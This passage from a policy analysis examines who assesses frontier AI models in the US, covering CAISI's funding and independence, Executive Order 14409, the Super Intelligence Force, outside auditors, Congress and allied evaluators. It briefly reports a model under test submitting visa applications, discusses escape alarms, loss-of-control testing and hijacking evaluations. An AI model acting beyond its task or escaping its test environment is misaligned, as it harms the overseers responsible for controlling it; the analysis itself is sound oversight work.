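Suppose the centre finds that an unreleased American model can take over a company network without help. Specialists from the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies may already know through the TRAINS taskforce, and they can tell their own superiors. If the test was classified, the public may never hear of the result.

The centre's managers can also send the result through NIST to the Commerce Secretary, who could raise it when the lead agencies under Executive Order 14409 consult him. CNA reported in October that CAISSI plays a role in the framework but did not explain what that role is.

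With Biden's memorandum gone, no published rule requires the centre to report its findings to the president, or the NSA to read or answer them. Findings probably spread only as far as the specialists who helped produce them can pass them on. A civilian lead would need at least a fixed deadline for sending its draft to the security agencies, and those agencies would need the right to add a dissent or a classified annex.

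### Money, access and secrets

The most practical objection to giving CAISI the lead is its small size. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two years before. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts that at about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer also counts half of a $10 million government loan, spread over two years, which brings the American figure to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

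The difference seems to show in the results. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have reported some privately, but that is a poor record for the body that would lead American assessments.

Supporters reply that Congress could fix this cheaply. Rosen and Covino want at least $84 million a year, which would roughly match British funding. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported that in January he wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. By July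 he was calling testing and evaluating models important work, and he said it was hard to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry.

Access is voluntary, so a developer could withhold its best model or end the agreement. This is a weakness, but not a reason to prefer the NSA, whose early access under Executive Order 14409 is also voluntary. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has left if companies hire their own outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit what a hired evaluator sees, or stop using it, with little explanation to anyone. A company can also refuse CAISSI, but the government would then know about the refusal.

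The centre's limited reach into classified matters is harder to overcome. Its published biology test of GLM-5.2, for example, measured whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave useless instructions would have looked dangerous. The Energy Department's laboratories could check the answers. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, CAISI was already supposed to work with those laboratories, as well as with the Defense and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

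Rosen and Covino would also widen the centre's testing to cover loss of control, the automation of AI research, and how well safeguards work. Testing for loss of control depends little on secret intelligence, so a civilian evaluator could reasonably lead it.

### A judge that also promotes the industry

CAISI doesn't want to use the models for hacking, but its parent department wants American companies to sell them. When Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Oduro (2025), a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, pointed out in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* that the centre's new tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign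 governments and ensuring American dominance of international AI standards. Oduro also noted that the old institute's aim of working with universities and civil society had been replaced by that of serving as industry's main point of contact.

This could bias the centre towards leniency with American companies and harshness with Chinese ones. Its published reports are somewhat reassuring about its treatment of Chinese companies. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its nearest American equivalent, and that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. But comparisons with Chinese rivals are weak evidence of whether the centre would publish a finding that embarrassed an American company in the month of a product launch. It has published no evaluations since the summer.

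Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to another department, according to Transformer's sources. The Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and it has less of a duty to promote their products. The Department of War was also mentioned, but a move there would bring back the problem of an evaluator whose department wants to use the models it tests.

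### Bills to put the centre into law

No statute establishes CAISI, so a president or a Commerce Secretary could close it or change its purpose. Three proposals from 2026 would give it a legal basis.

- **The Future of AI Innovation Act.** Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it on 26 February, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but did not become law.
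- **The Great American AI Act.** Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It would also override many state AI laws, which cost it most Democratic support.
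- **The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363).** This narrower bill, also Obernolte's, has got furthest. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June.

The committee's version authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient", offered an amendment for $100 million, and then withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources instead cited a House rule that capped the bill at $20 million. The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers.

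The bill would mostly let the centre continue its current work, with more security and a little more money. It would not require developers to submit models, or require other agencies to act on the results. The Great American AI Act would go further by making frontier companies hire licensed auditors overseen by the centre, but the companies could ignore the auditors' recommendations.

The committee vote is the latest step reported for H.R. 9363. If the bill has not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, said in June that she would have supported the $100 million. But an authorisation only permits spending, and the appropriations committees could keep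 giving the centre $10 million a year.

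## The case for White House direction, and the worry about independence

Neither the NSA nor the Commerce Department's testing centre can give orders to the other. If they disagree about a model, the dispute can go up to the Secretary of War and the Commerce Secretary, who are equals in the cabinet. After that, only the president or someone acting for him can settle it. The argument for White House direction is that he should have people ready to settle disputes before they start, so that there is still time to act on the decision.

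### Why the White House might do better

Responsibility is badly scattered. Executive Order 14409 gives three agencies the lead on the cyber benchmark and the voluntary framework, and tells them to consult three more officials. If each of the six took a week to review a draft before passing it on, the process would take 42 days, but the order gives the government access to a covered model for at most 30. A lead agency could send the draft to everyone at once, but it cannot make another department answer. A White House official with the president's backing can set a deadline and decide what to do if somebody misses it.

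Agencies also don't reliably share what they have. The early distribution of Mythos, for example, left out CISA, and no published rule requires the NSA to send its results to the testing centre.

Agencies may also not know whom to tell about an incident. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that, according to a State Department spokesman, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The order doesn't name the State Department among the agencies to lead or consult, and anyone drafting a list of AI evaluators would be unlikely to think of it. But odd visa applications could be an early sign that a model does things its developer never intended, and visa officers can't be expected to know that the NSA would want to hear about them. A central office could at least give them an obvious place to report.

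Another argument for White House direction is accountability. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued in a 2001 article that presidential control makes agencies more effective and easier for voters to hold responsible. If the government cleared a model that then helped someone shut down a hospital network, people would blame the president, whichever agency had run the test. Since voters can't remove the head of a testing centre, the president has a fair claim to decide which risks the agencies look at first and how quickly they must report.

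This is a strong case, and it would be hard to run a 30-day review without something like it.

But voters can hold a president accountable only if they can find out what his agencies told him. Because the framework is unpublished, they would struggle to tell whether he had ignored a warning or never received one.

The White House isn't always quick or steady. In May, Trump called off the signing of the order a few hours before it was due to happen, then signed a changed version twelve days later. If one office makes the decisions, companies also have only one office to lobby.

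### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced his own answer on Sunday 4 October. The Super Intelligence Force has four leaders, who report to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. His three deputies are:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
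- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources department
- Emil Michael, the Department of War's under secretary for research and engineering.

The force has to bring together people who disagree about AI. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Michael and the investor David Sacks worry that regulation would slow American companies. The intelligence agencies had also been asking for a larger role in evaluating models before Clayton got the job, according to *Ο Τραμπ δημιουργεί τη «Super Intelligence Force»*, a Greek article from Reporter.gr that relays Washington Post reporting.

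Most of what is known about the force's charter comes from a leak. The Croatian outlet N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"* reports that POLITICO obtained a copy and that three unnamed people confirmed it was genuine. The charter directs the force to recommend how the government and companies could respond better to threats. It also calls for a report on AI risks that covers cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter singles out biosecurity and attacks on water supplies.

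The force must also review how AI companies report breaches and jailbreaks to the government. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the force may consider whether the law should require such reports. A legal requirement would be a real change, since the government now relies largely on companies to report voluntarily.

#### The 120-day clock

According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. The force is supposed to give Trump and Wiles its report by the end of that period, which is 12 February 2027 counting from the meeting. Under the leaked charter, Wiles can extend the force or hand its work to another agency.

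The coordinator is temporary, at least officially. Kupor told Curi that AI regulation might end up divided among federal agencies. That could be sensible, but it would bring back the original problem unless someone kept the power to settle disputes between them.

The leaders divided up the work at the October meeting. According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Michael runs a committee on reporting and response, Kupor runs one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson runs one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a group on implementing the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September.

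Michael's committee matters most for capability assessment because it is supposed to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. These reports can reveal abilities that tests missed, so whoever receives them first will know a good deal that other evaluators don't. If the Department of War, which also buys and uses the models, receives them first, the other agencies will need a guarantee that they will get copies.

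#### The science advisers' report

The force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. It will cover three areas:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and "dual-use applications", meaning work that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability".

This range is wider than the order's, which covers only cyber capabilities. CNA reported that Clayton told CNBC Sacks would lead the risk study. Sacks was Trump's AI adviser until March and opposed the May draft of the order, so people who want more regulation may not trust his choice of questions. His conclusions could still be sound, and the council could make them easier to trust by publishing its evidence.

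The first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. That same week, the force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, which means relying on laws that Congress mostly wrote for other purposes.

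Two Democratic representatives criticized the initiative, the Hindustan Times reported. Lori Trahan said it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections. Kupor responded to such complaints in his interview with Curi, saying that a law based on what people know today could soon be out of date and do unintended harm. That is a fair objection to putting technical thresholds in law, but a weaker one to a law that only says who must report to whom.

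#### The December meeting with companies

On 3 December members of the force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to the White House statement that CNA reported.

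If the companies use all their allotted time, the force will have twelve days to look at the results before its own deadline. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord.

### Which evaluators have a seat

The table shows the status of the main agencies that test or judge AI models. It combines the leaked charter with press reports, including *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026), which names Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members. Nobody has published a full list of members, so an agency marked "not named" may still be represented.

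| Body | Part in assessing AI | Place on the force |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI | Coordinates intelligence estimates | Its director is chair |
| NSA | Sets the threshold for covered models | Member |
| Department of War | Tests and uses models | Michael is a vice-chair; Secretary Pete Hegseth is reportedly a member |
| Treasury | Joint lead on the benchmark and framework | Bessent is a member |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Medical and biological expertise | Member |
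| National Cyber Director | Consulted on the benchmark and threshold | Joint head of the accord group; membership not reported |
| CISA | Joint lead on the benchmark and framework | Not named; the force is to work with its parent department |
| Commerce, including CAISSI | Tests models, mostly with unclassified methods | Not named |
| Energy | Nuclear, chemical and biological expertise | Not named |

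The security agencies are well represented, but the civilian testers may be missing. Commerce's absence from the reported lists is odd because Curi's unnamed sources say the department manages the voluntary reviews of new models, which have covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Earlier sources told Axios that no single office ran these reviews. If Curi's sources are right, the force could make recommendations about model testing without the people who do much of it.

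### What happened to CAISSI in 2026

The fullest public account of CAISSI's year is an Associated Press story of 8 November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It reports some events as fact and attributes others to unnamed people.

In April the centre, then still called CAISI, got a new director, whom the administration fired within days. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Cairncross and the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre. The invitation is less certain, because the claim comes from a senior Commerce official who spoke anonymously to The Information in October. Reuters repeated the claim.

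A second director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has been the centre's acting director since then. CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, then stopped publishing them. In August, members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Its source, an unnamed White House official, attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the department for comment.

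The November story has a similar claim from two different people, both former government officials, who said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story does not name the office, so this may be the October plan or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead sent a statement about the Super Intelligence Force.

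The evidence for the co-management, the move and the informal reporting line comes entirely from anonymous sources. But they include people from the White House, the Commerce Department and outside the government, and their accounts are consistent, so the general picture is probably right. Anyone can confirm on the centre's website that the reports stopped.

If Lutnick did invite the two White House officials in April, their involvement alone probably didn't end CAISI's publishing, which continued for about three months afterwards.

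### Independence against influence

ABC News reported that critics of the new arrangement fear the White House will politicise decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

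Evaluators who have watched one director leave within days and another resign may start to soften their drafts even if nobody gives them an improper order. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures, which he claimed, without evidence, were rigged. Since then, officials who produce figures that are awkward for him have known that they might lose their jobs.

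The reply to the worry about independence is that an evaluator can be independent and still have no effect. Before these changes, CAISI was small and had no formal role in deciding which models were covered. Others quoted by the Associated Press argue that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

The argument about prominence is stronger than it first appears, because Cairncross and Kratsios are among the people the NSA Director must consult before making a determination. If CAISSI's senior staff report to them, the two can raise in that consultation a CAISSI finding that contradicts the NSA's, even though CAISSI itself has no right to take part.

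The argument about money has less support. The centre's budget had not grown by November. Congress sets that budget, and Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January, may be reluctant to fund what looks like an arm of Trump's White House.

Britain's example suggests that an AI institute can be close to the head of government and still be independent. UK AISI has continued to publish research since it moved to the Cabinet Office, and the prime minister made its directors' November warning public. The British government announced the move, and people know who runs the institute. CAISSI, by contrast, has a part-time head, a reporting line that only anonymous officials have described, and no recent reports. Those seem to be better reasons for concern than its closeness to the president.

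### Choosing the question and changing the answer

A president can legitimately direct an agency's assessments by choosing which models it tests first, which dangers it looks for and when it reports. Trump's AI Action Plan did this when it told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. Altering the agency's findings is different, because people who rely on the assessment no longer know what the evidence showed.

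In the hypothetical example, a model broke into 30 of 50 simulated company networks. The White House would be directing the assessment if it asked the testing centre to repeat the work on hospital networks. An official who changed the 30 to 12, or deleted the finding from the summary, would be altering the assessment.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose the White House tells the centre to test the model only with its safeguards on, and the model breaks into two networks. That number is accurate, and a report that explains the test conditions would be honest. But an official who knew about the first result and presented only the second would mislead readers. Refusing to publish can mislead the public in much the same way, even if government officials see the full result.

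The Commerce Department has faced concerns about its agencies' independence before. On 1 September 2019 Trump wrote that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama, among other states. The National Weather Service's office in Birmingham, Alabama, soon told people that the state would see no impact. On 6 September the weather service's parent agency, which is part of the Commerce Department, criticised the Birmingham office in an unsigned statement. The department's inspector general later found that department officials had driven the process that led to the statement. The forecasters had been right, and people could see this because the forecasts were public.

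Keeping CAISI inside the Commerce Department would not by itself protect it from political pressure. Publishing its evaluation results would help more, because outsiders could then compare officials' claims with what the evaluators measured.

No public evidence shows that anyone in the White House has altered a CAISI finding. The Associated Press story describes a fear that this could happen. The most suspicious fact is that CAISI stopped publishing reports, but this has several possible explanations, including the loss of two directors and the time spent on confidential reviews. A White House that wanted only flattering results would also have had good reason to keep publishing the comparisons with Chinese models, since the American models came out ahead.

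The lack of evidence that reports have been altered is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't spot changes to a report they have never seen. CAISI could make alteration harder to hide by always committing to its benchmarks in advance, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so that nobody can pick the tests afterwards to suit a conclusion. It could also keep the evaluators' original report alongside any White House comments, and let the congressional committees that oversee it read both.

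The 2004 law that created ODNI also protects its intelligence analysts by requiring the office to have someone they can go to with complaints about political pressure. CAISI's evaluators would benefit from the same protection, particularly if their managers now work for the president.

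## The case for consulting people outside the executive

The NSA, CAISSI and the Super Intelligence Force all answer to the president. If they all miss something, or all have a reason to keep quiet about it, the official deciding on a model needs other sources. Companies, independent researchers, members of Congress and allied governments each know things that the agencies don't. Most of them also have a stake in the result, so it makes sense to limit their powers while still consulting them.

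### The developer

The developer has watched the model improve during training and knows which tools help it perform best. The developer can also compare it with stronger models reserved for its own staff and, after release, see how people misuse it. Government evaluators can't learn all this in 30 days. If they reported that a model had solved only 12 of 40 hacking tasks, the developer's engineers might notice that it had run out of time on 15 of the others.

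The developer also has the most to lose from a bad result. It may play down a danger to avoid a delay, or exaggerate one because calling a model too powerful to release helps advertise it.

The developer could sensibly be asked to check the facts. The GAO, Congress's auditor, sends its draft reports to the agencies it has audited and prints their comments. A developer could likewise get five working days to comment on a test, and the official would read its comments alongside the finding. Such comments can be right. The GAO, for example, accepted Anthropic's criticism of its chatbot tests. Under Executive Order 14409, though, a developer might never see enough of the result to find a mistake. Evaluators could retire a few secret tasks after each test and show them to the developer, which would reveal much less than sharing the whole benchmark.

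Companies also want a say in the rules. When Trump signed the order, OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for frameworks informed by "technical expertise and broad stakeholder input", Fortune reported. The risk of capture is greater here than in testing, because evaluators can rerun a test to check a company's complaint about it but can't check in the same way a claim that a longer review would make America lose its lead. PPC Land (2026) cites a consultant, Craig McDonogh, who attributed the order's postponement in May to industry pushback. Agencies writing ordinary regulations usually have to publish a draft and accept comments from anyone, so competitors and critics can at least respond to a company's claims.

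Consulting competitors is harder to justify. A rival may be the first to find a way around a model's safeguards, but it may also win customers while the model is off the market. Amazon, whose warning figured in the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models, sells its own models but also owns a stake in Anthropic, so it is unclear whether such restrictions help or hurt it. Agencies could still use a rival's evidence if the rival declared its interests and handed over its prompts and logs. Government evaluators would then repeat the test, and the accused developer could reply.

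### Independent evaluators and academics

Outside researchers often know a narrow subject better than anyone in government. For example, Stanford researchers have shown that AI can help design viruses that attack bacteria. An evaluator judging whether a model could help with something more dangerous would want to talk to people who have done that kind of work.

Academics want to publish, which can conflict with keeping a test secret. Independent evaluators depend on developers for access. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models complete long tasks, tested GPT-5 under a nondisclosure agreement before the model's release in August 2025. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before it could be published. METR disclosed this, but an evaluator in that position might still hesitate to write something that could lose it access to the next model.

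The government could reduce this dependence by giving researchers access directly. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's June memorandum mentions a reserve of "top non-governmental experts" for national security work. Outside experts would be most useful while agencies are still designing a test. They would also need a way to record disagreements in writing, as members of the EU's scientific panel can.

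#### Research centres as assessors

Checking a classified test requires a security clearance and a secure building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy memo by Mingyan Liu dated 9 October, suggests using federally funded research and development centres, which already have both. Universities or non-profits usually run these centres, which work mainly for the government. Liu names four: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

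Liu objects that the NSA both helps write the benchmark and decides which models meet the threshold. The agency could wrongly class a harmless model as covered, or miss a dangerous one, and no outsider would be able to tell. Developers might also stop volunteering if they can't tell whether the NSA treats every company alike.

| Step | Under Executive Order 14409 | Under Liu's plan |
|---|---|---|
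| Write the benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same three agencies |
| Test the model | The three agencies, with no independent tester required | A research centre, which gets the model directly from the developer |
| Report the result | No report required | A classified report on methods, results and limitations, sent to the agency that sponsors the centre |
| Decide whether the model is covered | NSA Director | NSA Director, with the centre's report |

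The memo's introduction says the centres would assess "evaluation standards", which suggests they would review the benchmark itself, but in the detailed plan they only test models against it. If the benchmark left out the control systems of power stations, a centre could test a model perfectly and still miss any danger the model posed to them.

The plan would still improve on the present process. For each standard, a centre could report that a model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined", so officials would know when a result was too close to call. The centre would also keep its logs and code so that another cleared evaluator could look for errors later.

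The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Their agreements restrict outside work, so a developer can't offer them a consulting contract. But agencies with a role in the order sponsor all four, and the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre works for the NSA, so it would need some courage to tell its main customer that a determination was wrong. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". Sending each report to the National Cyber Director and the Director of CISA as well, both of whom the NSA Director has to consult anyway, would help by providing something close to a recorded dissent.

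Cost is another difficulty. Liu estimates that the centres would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, figures that also appear in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The centres would start with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At the later annual cost, that is $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation.

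One alternative is to give the money to CAISSI, since even the lowest of these figures is twice its annual allocation. Liu objects that the centre is too small to test models at the speed required and that it sits outside the national security agencies to which the order gives authority. The first objection is weak, because the money would help to fix the problem. The second is stronger, at least while the order stands.

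Adding a tester also takes time. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have staff, secure buildings and contracts. But the plan has the Department of War issue a new task order for every model, and a slow contracting office could use up much of the 30 days. Agreeing on a standing order before any model arrived would avoid that delay.

#### Public criteria for trusted partners

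Liu's other proposal is for NIST to write and publish criteria, after taking public comments, for choosing which organisations get a covered model early. The order has no criteria for this beyond its general aim of making critical infrastructure safer. NIST, which is part of Commerce, would consult the NSA and CISA, reversing the roles that Commerce and the security agencies have under the order.

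An applicant would have to:

- explain what it would use the model for in protecting critical infrastructure
- show that it can keep the model secure
- accept responsibility for recording and overseeing its use
- offer a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gets.

An applicant could be a customer of the developer, but could not be chosen for that reason. The government would also review the partners periodically.

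With published criteria, a water company could work out whether to apply, which it can't do now, and favouritism would be easier to spot. Liu points to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which began in 2021 with members such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft and never published clear rules for joining. CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how membership worked.

Some of the criteria would be hard to apply. NIST would struggle to compare a bank's commercial gain with a public benefit, and a strict security test could exclude the small hospitals that most need help. Still, the proposal is cheap, at about $2.5 million to start and less than $1 million a year afterwards. Liu wanted the criteria in place before the first partners were chosen, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to selected partners in June.

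### Auditors whom the companies hire

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September, also involves outsiders. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee them all.

The auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026) and reports to the board committee (also in Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). None of the four commitments calls for the auditor to report to the government or the public.

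Suppose a company has an alarm that should alert staff whenever a model tries to leave its test environment. An auditor sets off the alarm 50 times and tells the committee that nobody responded three of those times. This finding is useful and may make other people safer. But an official deciding whether the model is covered needs to know what the model could do if it got out, and the company may never have asked the auditor to investigate that.

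An adviser to the government would answer the government's questions and report to it, whereas a company's auditor works within limits set by the company, which can also replace it. Desai (2026), who runs Schellman, a firm that sells such audits, points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. She warns that an auditor could end up judging controls it had helped to design, or that customers could mistake a narrow check for approval of the whole model. Her firm would benefit from stricter qualification rules, but the gaps are real. The accord also has no government-appointed auditor or standard testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

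Financial auditing shows that company-paid auditors can still serve the public if the law gives them duties. American companies pay the accountants who check their books, but the law limits what else those accountants may sell them, and a separate board inspects the auditors' work. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company neither deals with it nor tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the auditor must tell the SEC. An AI auditor could have a similar duty to report a dangerous capability that the company had hidden. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

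AI companies might set the standards themselves. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Clayton may let them create a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Clayton used to chair the SEC, which oversees a similar body for stockbrokers and must approve its rules. Without similar oversight, the largest AI companies could write standards that suit themselves and smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

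At the meeting on 3 December, the companies also agreed to announce by the end of the year how they would stop models from getting into other systems "in unexpected ways", CNA reported. They had the same deadline for hiring their auditors, so it is too early to judge the audits.

### Congress

Members of Congress mostly know less than the agencies about what a model can do, but they hear from hospitals and water companies in their districts, and from employees who don't trust their own managers. Political interests could also affect how members describe a test result, since they might want to protect a local employer or embarrass the president.

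Congress can't have a right of concurrence over individual models. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't overturn an executive decision by a vote of one chamber. To overturn one, Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto.

Congress can, however, require the executive to notify it of decisions. The president must notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 15 or 30 days before going ahead, depending on the buyer. Congress has never blocked a sale through a joint resolution of disapproval, but administrations have delayed or changed sales after members objected. For AI, the NSA Director could notify the intelligence committees within a week of each determination and include any objections from the officials consulted. Because the notice would follow the determination, it would not take time from the 30-day assessment period.

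Hearings are a looser way to involve Congress. In January 2026 a House subcommittee questioned the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the AI Action Plan to help it prepare future laws. He was the only witness listed in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). A committee that hears only from the administration is unlikely to learn what the administration got wrong. It could learn more by inviting a test's authors and one of its critics, and by following up in writing, as members did when they asked why CAISI had stopped publishing.

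Briefing more members would make leaks more likely. It might also spread mistakes, as the conflicting accounts of the Mythos tests suggest. A short written notice would probably cause less confusion than a spoken briefing that members repeat from memory.

### Allied governments

An ally can run a second test of a model. It may also know about attackers who have not yet reached the United States, or notice that the model's safeguards fail in another language. But it may want to get early access for its own defenders or help its own AI companies. An ally that depends on American developers for access could be too lenient with them.

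British and American evaluators agreed to work together in April 2024. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published the Sonnet results that November and the o1 results in December.

The o1 tests show why a second opinion is useful. o1 solved 45 percent of the American institute's hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model tested. But it solved only 36 percent of the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, while the best comparison model solved 46 percent. Officials who saw only one of these results would have reached opposite conclusions about whether o1 was a step forward in hacking, depending on which one they saw.

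In November 2024, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together nine countries and the European Union. Its members have run joint exercises to find out how much differences in method or language change a model's results. This work is slower and less secret than testing an unreleased model, so it suits a larger group.

American support for the network's safety aims weakened in 2025. The US delegation to the Paris AI summit in February reportedly included nobody from the US institute, which was renamed in June without the word "safety". In December the network also removed the word from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator.

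Practical cooperation lasted better. In 2025 both countries' evaluators tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. In September OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws that, combined with another technique, let an attacker take control about half the time. The company fixed them within one business day. The two governments signed a technology agreement that month that included work between the institutes. The United States suspended the agreement in December during a trade dispute, but the institutes still assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

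Kimi K3 was probably an easy case politically because it came from China, so neither government had to criticise its own industry. The American centre has published no new reports since then, so outsiders can't tell whether joint testing continues. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes an informal White House reporting line, so British evaluators may also wonder whom their American colleagues now answer to.

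Sharing secret tasks with every member of the network would be risky. The United States could share them only with Britain, with which it already exchanges a great deal of intelligence, and develop unclassified methods with the other members. If both countries tested a model at the same time, the second test need not add any delay.

The NSA Director could start more simply by asking UK AISI what it has already found. UK AISI gets models through its own arrangements with developers, so it may have tested the same model. The order doesn't list foreign governments among those to consult, but it doesn't forbid asking them. The developer might have to agree to let UK AISI share its results, and it would be useful to know if the developer refused.

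## The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models: who was consulted and whether it mattered

In June 2026 Amazon warned officials about a weakness in Anthropic's new Fable 5, which led to the first American order restricting a frontier model. About a day after the warning, the Commerce Department restricted both Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Neither was available to the public or to most partners for at least two weeks. Much of what is known comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, who disagree about how much warning Anthropic got and whether it had permission to release Fable.

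### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and The Indian Express explains that its filters passed risky questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's best hacking models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

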